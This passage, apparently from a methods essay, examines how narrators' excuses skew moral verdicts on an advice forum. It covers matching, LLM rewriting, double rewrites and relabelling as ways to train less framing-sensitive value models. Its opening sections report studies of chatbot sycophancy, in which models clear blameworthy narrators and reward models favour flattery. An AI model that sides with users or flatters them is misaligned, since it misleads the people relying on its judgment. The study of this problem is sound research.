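| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1 | 38.3 |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4 | 44.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3 | 43.0 |

Random variation does not explain these gaps. Klem and Peters ran every pair three times on the websites, and all three runs gave the same classification in 91.4% of cases. The difference between API and website was significant for each model in every run.

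The websites may add instructions that make a model warmer, but the study can't identify the cause. Klem and Peters suggest that DeepSeek's lower rate on its website might partly reflect a Chinese emphasis on social harmony. That explanation seems weak, since the same company's model had by far the highest rate through the API. The table does show that a result found for a model in one setting may not hold in another. Someone who uses a chatbot to label or judge accounts should test it with the exact instructions and access they will use.

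These rates aren't directly comparable with the earlier average of 48%, because the models differ. They also depend on the same machine-written retellings. In one pair, a 15-year-old complains that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and in the retelling the mother describes a "much-needed" night with coworkers. A judge who clears the mother may be giving weight to her claim in the retelling that she needed the night out.

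### Do preference data teach it?

The results so far concern general-purpose models, which learn from many sources. Developers often train such models further on *preference data*, in which people choose between two responses, and these choices may reward siding with the user. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which describes an earlier version of the benchmark, tested this on 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets. The preferred responses contained more emotional reassurance and more hedging than the rejected ones, but the two groups did not differ in how often they accepted the assumptions in the user's question.

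That last comparison matters most for a value model. A response can comfort a narrator and still question their version of events, so a preference for comfort doesn't show that preference data reward accepting a slanted account. The lack of a difference in that comparison doesn't rule this out, because the measurements came from GPT-4o, whose ratings are noisy enough that they could hide a modest difference. When Klem and Peters later checked its ratings on forum posts, it rated 53% of 100 responses as accepting assumptions, compared with 31% and 36% for two human raters.

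The same paper tested several ways to reduce the problem, and the results show how a correction can seem to work. The test set had 2,000 posts whose narrators the forum blamed and 2,000 whose narrators it cleared. Adding a request for direct advice, "even if critical", was the best remedy for six of the eight models. When the reported rates for those six are averaged, the share of blamed narrators whom the models wrongly cleared fell from 48% to 26%, but the share of cleared narrators whom they wrongly blamed rose from about 23% to 46%. Average accuracy stayed at about 64%. The request made most of these models harsher without making them better at telling the two groups apart, although GPT-4o's accuracy rose slightly, from 72% to 75%.

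### Models trained on the verdicts

One of the remedies was fine-tuning, or further training, on the forum's own verdicts. Of these experiments, it is the closest to building a value model from forum data. The fine-tuned model did not beat the best untreated model on F1. However, the trial measured agreement with the forum, so a model could score higher either by judging conduct better or by learning what sways forum readers, such as excuses. The result therefore doesn't show whether training on verdicts makes a model more sensitive to framing.

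Training on forum verdicts could make a model less inclined to take the narrator's side, because forum readers blame many narrators whom chatbots clear. It could also teach the model which ways of telling a story persuade those readers. We can't infer which effect to expect from a chatbot's flip rate, because the verdict-trained model learns from different people and for a different purpose.

A builder can test the model directly by changing the framing of a set of accounts, keeping the events the same, and recording the average change in the predicted probability of blame for each kind of conduct. The builder can compare that change with a noise floor, estimated by making trivial edits to the accounts and by training several copies of the model from different random starting points to see how much their predictions differ. Repeated readings of the same text would not give a useful noise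 floor, because a classifier usually returns the same probability each time, and a floor of zero would make every tiny change look meaningful.

Human readers should judge the same versions. Suppose excuses lower the model's predicted blame for wrong acts by 20 points. If they lower readers' blame by the same amount, the model has reproduced the readers' response, and the problem is in the labels. If they lower readers' blame by only 5 points, most of the effect comes from the model or its training, and cleaner labels alone may not remove it.

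## Matching accounts that report similar events

*Matching* uses verdicts the forum already holds, whereas experiments with rewritten posts need new readers. The analyst looks for pairs of posts that report similar events in different ways, then compares how readers judged each post. Because the framing was not assigned at random, the result depends on how closely the events in each pair match.

### From posts to pairs

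Mozer, Miratrix and colleagues (2019), in *Matching with Text Data*, set out a general procedure for matching documents. For framing on a forum, it comes to six steps:

1. Define the treatment, which is the statisticians' word for the feature whose effect they want to know. Here, a post is "treated" if it uses excusing framing.
2. Represent the events in a form that software can compare, such as word counts, topics or a list of reported acts.
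3. Choose a measure of distance between two representations and a cutoff, or *caliper*, beyond which two posts can't form a pair.
4. Pair each treated post with the nearest untreated one, and drop posts that have no partner within the cutoff.
5. Read a sample of the pairs. If the events aren't similar, go back to step 2 or 3.
6. Compare the verdicts. This comes last because an analyst who has seen the result could keep adjusting the cutoff until they like it.

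Cosine distance is a common measure of how much two texts differ. Software turns each text into a list of numbers and treats the list as a direction in space. The distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their directions. If the numbers are word counts, two texts that use the same words in the same proportions have a distance of 0, and two that share no words have a distance of 1.

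Analysts also use the *propensity score*, the probability that a post is treated given what they have recorded about its events:

e(*x*) = P(treated | events = *x*)

In the forum of a thousand invented posts, the score is 0.8 for wrong acts and 0.3 for acceptable ones. Among posts with the same score, the recorded events no longer help to predict who made excuses. The score is a convenient summary when there are hundreds of features, but posts about different quarrels can have the same score. Analysts therefore often use the score as a second cutoff and choose the closest text among posts with similar scores.

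Suppose each plain post on the invented forum can serve as a partner only once. The 400 excusing posts about wrong acts then compete for 100 plain ones, and 300 of them drop out. All 150 excusing posts about acceptable acts find a partner. The average effect on the matched treated posts, which statisticians abbreviate as SATT, is

SATT = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>i</sub> (Y<sub>i</sub> − Y<sub>m(i)</sub>)

Here *N* is the number of pairs, Y<sub>i</sub> is 1 if readers blamed the narrator of treated post *i* and 0 if they didn't, and Y<sub>m(i)</sub> is the same for its partner. Excuses lower blame by 20 points in 100 of the pairs and by 10 points in the other 150, so the SATT is −14 points, compared with +13 in the raw comparison.

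The average effect over all thousand posts was −15 points. If each plain post could be matched more than once, all 550 excusing posts would have a match and the estimate would be −17 points. All three figures are correct, but they describe different sets of posts.

### Why men get more blame

In *Moral judgments in online discourse are not biased by gender*, Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales (2024) used matching to study whether the narrator's gender affects the verdict. They collected 33,421 posts whose narrators stated their gender and age. The odds of blame were 2.21 times as high for men as for women. Their totals imply that readers blamed about 31% of the men and 17% of the women. Either readers judge men more harshly for the same conduct, or men post about conduct that deserves more blame.

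The treatment was the narrator being a man. Two posts could be paired only if they had the same main topic, narrators within five years of age, and close propensity scores. From the eligible pairs, an algorithm chose the set with the smallest total cosine distance between *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a language model produces so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

A second language model estimated the propensity score, which was the probability that a man had written the post. Betti and colleagues removed tags such as "F26" before training the model, but it learned another shortcut. For a post about whether to attend a father's funeral, in which the narrator mentions "my wife", it estimated a 96% probability that the narrator was male. When they changed "wife" to "husband", the probability fell to 5%. Two posts that differed only in that word would be an ideal pair,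 but their scores would have been too different for them to be matched.

They therefore retrained the model while randomly swapping the gendered words in each post for their counterparts half the time. "Wife" then no longer indicated the writer's gender, and the two versions of the funeral post scored 26% and 25%. A post about pregnancy still scored 2% or 3%, because the situation itself indicates that the writer is a woman. The swapping made more posts eligible for matching but did not change the estimated effect much.

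At a maximum distance of 0.25, the procedure found 699 pairs, and the odds ratio fell to 1.52. Five raters then judged the similarity of 100 pairs, with three raters per pair. They considered 63% similar (the paper also gives 61%).

| Posts compared | Extra blame for men (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All posts, unmatched | about 14 | – |
| 699 matched pairs | 6 | 2 to 10 |
| Rated pairs, similar | 3 | −10 to 16 |
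| Rated pairs, not similar | 30 | 14 to 46 |

Betti and colleagues conclude that readers aren't biased by gender, and that poor matches account for the remaining 6 points. The first conclusion is too strong, because the estimate comes from about 63 similar pairs and its interval includes zero, the 6-point effect and the whole raw gap. Narrowing the interval to 3 points either side would take roughly 1,200 similar pairs.

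The explanation for the 6 points is plausible but incomplete. If poor matches only reintroduced the raw gap, they should show a difference of about 14 points, not 30. The 100 rated pairs imply an effect of about 13 points, twice the figure for all 699. Chance could produce both discrepancies in a sample this small, which is a reason not to base the title's claim on it. The data better support the more modest conclusion that, among posts with a close match, differences in the situation explain much of the gap and any direct effect of gender is probably below 10 points.

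The design also assumes that every post gets the same kind of readers and that the readers' gender makes no difference. In the data of Hou and colleagues, women wrote about four-fifths of the comments on both men's and women's posts, but commenters were about 3 points more lenient toward their own gender. That leniency alone would make verdicts about 2 points harsher for male narrators, well within the range that the matched pairs allow.

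### Who posts what

If readers treat similar stories alike, the raw gap must come from differences in the stories. Betti and colleagues suggest that men are more willing to post about conduct that might be wrong because they take more risks and are overconfident about what others will accept. They suggest that women withhold more of these stories and use the forum more for support, sometimes posting stories in which they clearly did nothing wrong.

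The raters' scores for how far each narrator had caused the events provide some evidence for this. Men scored higher than women in dissimilar pairs, but there was no significant difference in similar pairs. Narrators who had caused more of the events also tended to get more blame. But the research cited on men's and women's habits includes studies of stock trading and cancer support groups, which may not apply to family quarrels. The design also can't show whether men get into worse situations or are more willing to post about them, since either would put the same stories on the forum.

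### Framing as the treatment

No published study seems to have matched forum accounts of similar events to estimate the effect of framing. The closest is *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (2024), which estimates how anger in a forum post affects the verdict. It uses a language model to change how angry a post sounds instead of matching existing posts, and the verdicts come from Claude, not from forum readers.

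In a study of political news, Mozer and colleagues tried to separate an outlet's choice of stories from how it tells them. They matched 150 articles from each of 13 outlets to a common set of stories and compared how favorable readers found the articles to each party. After matching, Breitbart, Fox News and *The Wall Street Journal* looked friendlier to Democrats, so their choice of stories explained part of their apparent slant. Most differences between outlets remained, which suggests they came from how the outlets told the stories, although the estimates for individual outlets were imprecise.

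Mozer and colleagues compared only nouns and verbs to keep the slant out of the matching. They warn that matching on every word can hide the difference under study. If "happy" counts toward both the matching and the measure of sentiment, closely matched texts will use it about equally often and so appear similar in sentiment.

Matching accounts works less well for quarrels than for news. Many outlets report the same plane crash, but two forum posts rarely describe the same argument, so the best available match is a similar one. Much of the framing also comes from the verbs. "She screamed at me" and "she raised her voice" may describe the same event differently, or they may accurately describe two different events.

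Embeddings have a similar problem, because they reflect tone as well as events. Suppose a coder scores excuses from 0 to 10 and calls a post excusing if it scores above 5, and that each point lowers blame by 2 percentage points. A typical excusing post scores 8 and a typical plain one scores 2, so the true difference in blame is 12 percentage points. If the closest pairs in the embedding match posts that score 6 with posts that score 4, the analyst will find a difference of only 4 percentage points, even if the events match perfectly.

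A tighter cutoff makes this worse. In the gender study, the estimated effect shrank as the cutoff tightened, and Betti and colleagues could reasonably credit better matches, because closer matching doesn't reduce the difference in the narrators' declared gender. Closer matching does reduce the difference in how much the narrators make excuses, so a shrinking effect of framing could mean that the analyst has removed either the confounding or the framing differences themselves.

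A propensity model that reads the full text would also fail, because it would learn to detect the excuses themselves, much as the gender model detected "my wife". Few excusing and plain posts would then have similar scores. Neubrander and colleagues describe the same failure for representations that encode the treatment. Betti and colleagues could swap "wife" for "husband" without changing the events, but there is no equivalent swap for "I didn't waste his time". Calculating the score from a separate record of the events is safer.

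### What to match on

Mozer and colleagues evaluated match quality, though only for news. They tried 130 combinations of text representation and distance metric on 3,361 articles from Fox News and CNN. Survey participants rated pairs of articles from 0 (unrelated) to 10 (the same event), and the researchers used these ratings to estimate the average quality of the pairs each combination produced.

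| What the method compared | Pairs found | Average quality (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted word counts, by cosine distance | 582 | 7.06 |
| Ten topics, in two bins | 1,605 | 1.41 |
| Thirty topics, in three bins | 50 | 5.69 |
| Averaged word vectors, various methods | 450–891 | 0.41–6.37 |

The two topic methods in the table also used a score that predicted the outlet. Of the 30,647 pairs the methods found, 77% came from a single method, so the choice of method largely determines which documents an analyst compares.

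Word counts probably did well because news stories contain distinctive names, such as "AirAsia". Forum narrators are anonymous and write about "my sister" or "my roommate", so shared words are weaker evidence that the events are alike. The word-vector result may not hold for newer embedding models that encode whole passages, because Mozer and colleagues averaged the vectors of single words. Researchers are still working on how to compare stories, the subject of a recent shared competition, *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026).

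Topics are too broad to establish that two narrators did similar things. Betti and colleagues used six topics, including "Family" and "Work and money", plus a category for everything else. Two posts about families may have nothing else in common. Requiring a shared topic can rule out absurd pairs, but finding good matches requires a more detailed comparison.

An event list records who did what to whom. The raters in the gender study needed that information because they treated a story in which the narrator yells at a relative as different from one in which the relative yells at the narrator, although the two share a topic and many words. People or a language model could fill in a form for each account, recording what the narrator did, what the other party had done first, whether anyone had made a promise, what harm followed and what reasons the narrator gave. The analyst would then require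 an exact match on the few facts that matter most to blame and a close match on the rest.

Framing can still affect the event list. A reader may record a hostile act after reading "shut the door in his face" but not after reading "closed the door." A simple test is to compare the lists from the two accounts of the salesman's visit, which should be the same except for the claimed motive of saving his time. Event lists are the most promising choice in principle, but Mozer and colleagues didn't test them.

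### Reading the pairs

Standard numerical checks can miss bad matches. The matched samples in the gender study passed two such checks, which compared the average and spread of the men's and women's propensity scores, but more than a third of the pairs that people read weren't similar. The raters' scores also weren't significantly related to the distance between the posts. Distances and ratings agreed much better in the news study, where a model based on 104 distance measures predicted ratings of new pairs with a correlation of 0.94. But those pairs ranged from unrelated to nearly identical, while Betti and colleagues' raters saw only pairs that had passed the cutoff. Agreement is harder to detect within that narrower range.

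Poor matches seem to have exaggerated an effect in the gender study, but they can do more harm in a study of framing by hiding most of one. Suppose 63% of pairs on the invented forum match well and show the true effect of −14 points, while the other 37% pair excusing and plain posts at random and show the raw difference of +13. The average would be −4, and an analyst might conclude that excuses hardly matter.

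"Similar" also needs a strict definition. All three raters gave the highest score to a pair of posts in which a teenager refuses to lend their mother money. In one, the mother has owed her son money for over a year, and he offers to buy her groceries instead. In the other, the daughter lent her mother $30 the week before, and the mother now wants $100 toward a relative's flight. The situations are similar, but a reader might reasonably judge the two refusals differently.

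Raters in a framing study should answer two questions about the two posts in a pair: whether they report equally blameworthy conduct, and whether they differ in framing. A pair is useful only if both answers are yes. The raters shouldn't see the verdicts. Ideally, one group would compare the conduct from event lists, and another would compare the framing from the full posts.

It also helps to check particular facts across the whole matched sample. In a study of hospital patients with sepsis, Mozer and colleagues found that nurses' notes mentioned the heart drug Lasix for 10% of patients who had a heart scan and 28% of those who didn't. Matching on numerical records alone barely reduced the difference, while adding the text of the notes reduced it considerably. A forum auditor could count promises, threats and injuries in the same way. If 30% of the excusing posts report a broken promise and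 only 15% of their plain partners do, the pairs aren't yet similar enough to compare their verdicts.

### What matching discards and what it can't see

The 699 pairs used only 6% of the posts by men, so Betti and colleagues warn against applying their estimate to the whole forum. In a study of framing, the discarded posts would include conduct that people almost never describe plainly. If everyone who admits to hitting someone also explains why, there is no plain account to match with theirs, and the overlap condition fails. The estimate would then cover only conduct that people report both with and without excuses, which may be mostly minor offenses. A looser cutoff wouldn't fix this, because it would pair the hitting with something milder.

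Matching can't detect omissions, because it compares accounts and not events. A post that leaves out a broken promise can be paired with one whose narrator never made a promise. This doesn't necessarily bias the estimated effect of framing on readers, who didn't know about the promise either. But if the promise came out in the comments, some readers would be basing their verdicts partly on a fact that the matching didn't include.

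A model trained only on the matched posts would still learn to reward excuses. In the 250 pairs from the invented forum, framing is no longer related to conduct, but excuses still lower the blame readers assign. Matching removes the confounding from a measurement, but it doesn't fix the training labels because they still reflect readers' response to framing.

The builder could instead give each excusing post the verdict of its plain partner. With perfect pairs, the excusing posts about wrong acts would then have an average blame rate of 80%, the same as when that content is told plainly. But each label would depend on perhaps eight judgments of one other post, about a quarrel that was only similar. The 300 excusing posts without a partner would get no new label.

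## Rewriting accounts before judging or training

Matching left 300 of the invented forum's excusing posts without a plain partner. A language model can write each missing partner by retelling the post without its excuses. This keeps every post, and both versions report the same events if the rewrite is faithful.

The post about moving day is a good test case:

> My friend asked me to help her move. I'd had a brutal week, and I was worried I'd hurt my back and be no use to anyone, so on Saturday morning I told her I couldn't come. She went ballistic. My sister and both my roommates think she owes me an apology.

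The narrator had twice promised to help a friend, who turned down another offer because of those promises. The account omits these facts, so no procedure that starts from it can recover them.

### Four procedures

| Procedure | Instruction to the model | Main check | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral third-person rewrite | retell the account in neutral words, keep every fact and add none | compare the facts in the two texts | motives and remorse disappear along with the tone |
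| Event list | list who did what, and quote the passage behind each item | find each quotation in the account | a loaded description becomes an event |
| Other party's side | retell the conflict as the other party would, using only the reported events | trace every claim to the account | invented facts and a new slant |
| Several rewrites | write several plain versions independently | compare the versions | every version repeats the same mistake |

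A neutral rewrite of the moving-day post might read:

> Someone's friend asked them for help with a move. On Saturday morning, the person told her they couldn't come because their week had been tiring and they were worried about hurting their back. The friend became angry. The person's sister and two roommates think the friend should apologize.

This version leaves out the worry about being no use to anyone, which was part of the moral content because it was a claim about motive. It also had to replace "went ballistic", and "became angry" is only a guess at what the friend did.

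Better instructions prevent some of these losses. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva told the model writing their third-person versions not to change "activities, settings, or relationships". Their instructions for changing a trivial detail, such as the weather, also protected intentions and outcomes, and a builder should name those too. But in one of their third-person examples, a relationship still changed. The narrator's ex had said after the breakup that the narrator could keep his old gaming chair. The rewrite, at least in the extract they print, calls the ex a partner and leaves out the breakup. At least three of the four judges changed their verdict on that post.

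Shortening an account does more damage. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) used GPT-4o to cut forum posts to 100 words, remove any sign of whether the narrators thought they were right, and turn romantic partners into friends. These changes made sense in that study, where they were meant to keep the posts from clashing with participants' own chats. In training data, they would remove the narrators' remorse, many of the circumstances, and any obligations that partners have but friends don't.

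An event list for the same post could look like this:

- The friend asked the narrator for help ("asked me to help her move").
- The narrator canceled on Saturday morning ("told her I couldn't come").
- The narrator's stated reasons were a hard week, fear of a back injury and fear of being no use.
- The friend reacted strongly ("went ballistic"), but her words are unknown.
- The account doesn't state whether the narrator had agreed to help.

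The last item is the main advantage of a form over prose. If the form has a field for promises, readers can see when the account doesn't mention any, which is easy to miss in a smooth paragraph.

The list leaves out the sister and the roommates. *BayesBench* (2026), a test of how language models update their beliefs as evidence accumulates, splits forum posts into parts and puts the reactions of outsiders in a separate category. It counts those reactions as moral evidence, which seems too generous when the outsiders have heard only the narrator's version, but the separate category makes them easy to set aside. The narrator's justifications are harder to remove because they can contain relevant facts. In one example, someone feels guilty about keeping some muffins but thinks it less serious because the muffins would have been thrown away. Deleting the whole passage as an excuse would also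 delete a fact about how much harm the act did.

The list is easier to check if each item must quote the account, because software can confirm that the quotation appears there, though not that the item describes it fairly. *RewardExplainer* (2026), a method for finding out what a reward model rewards, has a language model first extract short verbatim passages and then limit its edits mostly to them.

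A model can also turn a list back into prose, so a builder can produce both a plain and an excusing version of the same record. *Harsher on Male?* (2026) includes instructions for turning a structured record of a quarrel into a first-person forum post. However, its records label the two parties "aggressor" and "victim", and copying those labels would put a verdict into a list meant to be neutral.

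A reconstruction from the other party's side is supposed to supply what the narrator played down:

> A friend had agreed to help me move on Saturday. That morning, with the van already outside, they canceled because their back might hurt. I told them I was upset. Now their sister and roommates want me to apologize.

The van is made up. The agreement to help is a correct inference, but nothing in the post confirms it, and the offer that the friend turned down is still missing. "Went ballistic" was harsh on the friend, and "I told them I was upset" is equally slanted in the friend's favor.

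An experiment in *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) suggests a possible source of the new slant. GPT-4o scored moral dilemmas from three positions, on a scale where higher scores apparently favor the narrator. It averaged 2.72 as an outsider, 3.30 as the narrator and 1.82 as the narrator's opponent. Llama 4 Maverick's scores moved in the same directions. The experiment tested only judging, but a model whose judgments shift toward the party it plays may well write that party's story with the same bias. Reconstructions are therefore more useful for finding questions the forum's readers needed to ask, such as "Had you agreed to help?", than as training text.

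Differences between several rewrites of an account show where the model is guessing. If the friend "became angry" in one plain version, "shouted" in another and "objected strongly" in a third, a reviewer knows which passage to reread. Averaging readers' verdicts over several versions also reduces random error. If the error that a single rewrite adds to the blame rate has a standard deviation of 10 points, averaging four independent rewrites halves it to 5. But if the model makes every narrator sound 4 points less blameworthy, the average will be 4 points too low however many versions it includes. Using models from different developers reduces this bias, provided they don't share it.

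### Old verdicts on new wording

The main mistake to avoid when training on rewritten accounts is keeping the old labels. Those labels are verdicts readers gave after seeing the original wording, including its excuses, so they still reflect the effect of the excuses after the text is rewritten.

On the forum of a thousand invented posts, suppose a perfect rewriter makes every account plain. All 500 accounts of the wrong act now look alike, but 100 of them carry verdicts on plain accounts and 400 carry verdicts on excusing ones. A model trained on them learns the average:

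(100 × 0.80 + 400 × 0.60) / 500 = 0.64

For the acceptable act, it learns (350 × 0.20 + 150 × 0.10) / 500 = 0.17.

| Training data | Blame, wrong act | Blame, acceptable act |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rewrites with the old verdicts | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| Plain rewrites with fresh verdicts | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The first row matches the model that ignored framing in the earlier comparison of penalties. Rewriting every account and keeping the labels therefore has the same effect as withholding the framing from the model, but takes more work. The model assigns the wrong act 16 points too little blame, even when the narrator confessed plainly. This mistake is easy to miss because the rewriter makes two tellings of one event identical, so the model gives them identical scores.

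In practice, rewriters are imperfect, which makes the problem worse. If the rewritten accounts keep some trace of the excuses, such as extra length, training on the old labels still rewards the model for detecting it.

In other kinds of debiasing, a rewritten sample can reasonably keep its original label. *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite samples until a superficial feature, such as a negation word, no longer predicts the label. If the label describes what the text means and the rewrite preserves that meaning, the label is still correct. On an advice forum, the framing helped to produce the verdict that serves as the label, so the label may no longer be correct after the framing is removed.

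### Paying for fresh verdicts

The remedy is to have new readers judge the rewritten accounts, which is expensive. Eight judgments on each of the 32,766 accounts in Scruples is about 262,000 judgments. If each takes two minutes and readers earn $12 an hour, the total cost is about $105,000.

Choosing a plain first-person account as the standard saves some of that money. Posts that are already plain would barely change, so their old verdicts would still roughly apply, and the invented forum would need new verdicts on 550 posts instead of 1,000. The builder could train on only the 450 plain posts and pay nothing for new verdicts, but the training set would then have few or no examples of conduct that people rarely report without an excuse. A third-person standard saves nothing, because it changes the wording of every post.

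Relabeling only a sample costs even less. Suppose the builder samples 50 excusing posts about wrong acts and 50 about acceptable acts, then collects eight judgments of each original from one group of readers and eight of each plain rewrite from another. If all 1,600 judgments are independent, they would show that removing the excuses raises blame by about 20 points, give or take 6, for wrong acts and about 10 points, give or take 5, for acceptable acts. The builder can add these amounts to the old blame rates of the remaining excusing posts. The adjusted rates will be right on average for each kind of act, but not for individual posts whose excuses were unusually persuasive or unpersuasive.

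The paid readers need to judge the originals too, because they may be harsher or kinder than the forum's readers. If they blame everyone 5 points more, comparing their verdicts on the rewrites with the forum's verdicts on the originals would give an effect of 25 points for wrong acts instead of 20.

A language model could supply the new verdicts cheaply, but the labels would then reflect the model's moral judgments instead of the readers'. The labels would also depend on which model the builder chose. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's tests, pairs of judges given identical accounts agreed only 71% of the time on average.

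### Rewriting twice

When language models rewrite a text, they also fix spelling, smooth the grammar and change the length, even when instructed to change only one thing. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which uses rewrites to train reward models, describes producing ideal versions that differ in a single attribute as intractable and uses approximations instead. Readers who judge an original and its rewrite differently may therefore be responding to these unintended changes, or *artifacts*.

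Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, proposed rewriting twice so that both of the texts under comparison carry the same artifacts. They designed the method to measure how much a reward model's score depends on some property of a text. For excuses, it works like this:

1. Sort the accounts into excusing and plain.
2. Rewrite each account in the opposite style.
3. Rewrite the result back into the original style.
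4. Score the two rewrites, subtract the plain version's score from the excusing version's, and average the differences.

If *R* is the score and Re(*y*, style) is a rewrite of account *y*, an account that began with excuses contributes

R(Re(Re(*y*, plain), excusing)) − R(Re(*y*, plain)).

The original is only the starting point, and its score never enters the calculation.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on whether a movie review begins with a vowel, which shouldn't affect its score. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also fixed the typos, unasked, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points. A second rewrite began with a vowel again but had no typos, and it also scored −5.6, so comparing the two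 rewrites gives an estimated effect of zero. Across the dataset, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the single-rewrite estimate became increasingly negative. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60, far less than collecting new verdicts would.

The same arithmetic applies to the wrong act on the invented forum. Suppose tidier writing lowers blame by 6 points, whatever the framing.

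| Starting point | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect of excuses, one rewrite | Effect of excuses, two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excusing account | 60% | 74% (plain) | 54% (excusing) | −14 | −20 |
| Plain account | 80% | 54% (excusing) | 74% (plain) | −26 | −20 |

A single rewrite understates the effect for one group and overstates it for the other. Two rewrites recover the true 20 points in both.

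Reber and colleagues prove that the artifacts cancel on average if the rewriter makes the same kinds of side changes in both directions and those changes affect the score equally whether or not the text has the property. The first assumption is doubtful for quarrels. A rewriter can remove an excuse by deleting it, but may have to invent a reason to add one to a plain account. Reber and colleagues saw a mild version of this problem when they rewrote a neutral question about folding clothes to be positive and then negative again, and the result described the clothes as "annoyingly the same size". A rewriter could similarly add an illness to a plain account of a canceled promise, and readers would then respond to the illness as well as the style.

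*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) built on this idea, using double rewrites to test whether models that score chatbot responses overvalue length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, three people also judged each of 100 rewritten pairs, and the models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. Further training on rewritten examples reduced this modestly, to 32.5%. In those examples, the researchers had decided in advance that the response with more of the feature was worse. A builder working with forum verdicts can't do the same, because deciding that excuses shouldn't count doesn't determine how much blame the act deserves without them.

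*VoirDire* (2026), which combines the verdicts of several model judges, analyzes how much faulty rewrites can distort its results. Part of the worst-case error is proportional to the square root of the share of rewrites that change relevant content. Cutting that share from 4% to 1% would therefore only halve that part of the error, so a small share of bad rewrites can have a disproportionately large effect.

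Rewriting twice corrects a measurement, but it doesn't clean a training set, which contains only one version of each account. The danger in training is treating accounts differently. If the builder rewrites only the excusing posts on the invented forum, 73% of the rewritten accounts will report a wrong act, compared with 22% of the others, and a model could learn to treat good spelling as a sign of guilt. Every account should go through the same rewriter, including those the finished model will judge.

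### What reviewers can catch

Someone who reads an account and its rewrite side by side can catch invented or missing facts, such as an added van or an omitted breakup. They can also catch cases where the model didn't rewrite the text at all. GPT-4o sometimes answered a question instead of rewriting it until Reber and colleagues told it not to, and the same could happen with forum posts, which nearly always end with a question. Some edits for tone also change the facts. One rewrite meant to make a text negative changed its description of vegetables from "popular choices" to "unpopular choices".

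Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that even rewrites meant to preserve content can subtly change how much a person seems to have caused, how prominent their intentions are and how distant the people seem. A simple pass mark can hide unintended changes. One of their reviewers noticed such changes in 19 of 100 rewrites but still passed 99 of the 100 overall.

Checking that the conclusion survived isn't enough either, because a rewrite can keep the conclusion and still change how people respond to the text. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* used a language model to rewrite forum comments so that they sounded more open to the narrator's view, and 97.9% of the rewrites kept the original verdict. In a later experiment, participants rated such rewrites of human comments 1.5 points higher than the originals on a seven-point scale.

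A better check is to have reviewers list the acts, motives, harms and expressions of remorse in each version separately, without knowing which is the original. The builder can also plant errors to find out how many the reviewers miss. Suppose they catch 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%. If they also find six real errors in 100 rewrites, there are probably about 10 real errors in total, assuming these are as easy to spot as the planted ones.

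Reviewers can't confirm that the neutral wording is fair. "Went ballistic" should become "objected" or "screamed" depending on what the friend did, but neither the model nor the reviewer has that information. The model's choice may reflect its own moral leanings, for instance if it consistently describes anger as an overreaction. A builder can check for this by having models from two developers rewrite the same accounts and asking readers to judge both sets. If readers assigned blame differently between the sets, at least one model would be adding a slant. Agreement wouldn't rule out a slant, since both models may share it.

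### A partial account in an impartial voice

Even a perfectly faithful neutral rewrite leaves out whatever the original left out, but it reads like an impartial witness's report. Readers of the original could see that the narrator wanted an apology, and could trust the account less for that reason. The rewrite removes that warning without adding the missing facts.

There is slight evidence that language models respond to the change in voice. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, the models acting as judges explained their verdicts in more confident language after reading third-person versions. The number of words such as "clearly" minus the number of words such as "perhaps" rose by less than one per thousand words, so this is a weak sign of misplaced trust. Nobody seems to have tested whether people trust a one-sided account more when it is rewritten this way.

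The rewrite can keep the warning by attributing the claims, as in "According to the narrator, who was one of the two people involved, the friend became very angry." It can also include gaps from the event list, such as "The account doesn't show whether the narrator had agreed to help." These additions may make readers more suspicious of honest narrators, which is another reason to collect new verdicts on the exact wording given to the model.

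## Statistical adjustment and training for invariance

Statistical adjustment uses the forum's existing posts and verdicts, so it needs no rewritten accounts or new readers. The analyst records what conduct each account reports, then calculates how verdicts on excusing and plain accounts would compare if the accounts reported the same conduct. This was easy on the forum of a thousand invented posts, where we knew which acts were wrong. On a real forum, the analyst has to extract the conduct from the same text that contains the excuses.

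Extracting too little information from a text leaves differences in conduct uncorrected, but controlling for the whole text leaves no comparable texts that differ in tone. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, point out that, given the full text, the probability that it has a particular tone is either 0 or 1. Researchers who produce the texts themselves can have the same problem. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) explains that steering a text toward one concept may change its other features, and that controlling for an embedding of the whole text would correct for those changes but also reveal the treatment.

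### Three estimators

Suppose the analyst has an event list, or some other record of content, for each of *n* posts. The formulas below use these symbols:

- T<sub>i</sub> is 1 if account *i* makes excuses and 0 if it is plain.
- Y<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the verdict blames the narrator and 0 if it doesn't.
- c<sub>i</sub> is the recorded content of the account.
- μ<sub>1</sub>(*c*) and μ<sub>0</sub>(*c*) are the predicted blame rates for content *c* told with excuses and told plainly.
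- e(*c*) is the propensity score, the probability that an account reporting *c* makes excuses.

**Outcome regression** predicts both blame rates for every post and averages the difference:

(1/*n*) Σ<sub>i</sub> [μ<sub>1</sub>(c<sub>i</sub>) − μ<sub>0</sub>(c<sub>i</sub>)]

On the invented forum, this is the −15 points calculated earlier.

**Inverse-probability weighting** gives more weight to posts whose framing is unusual for their content:

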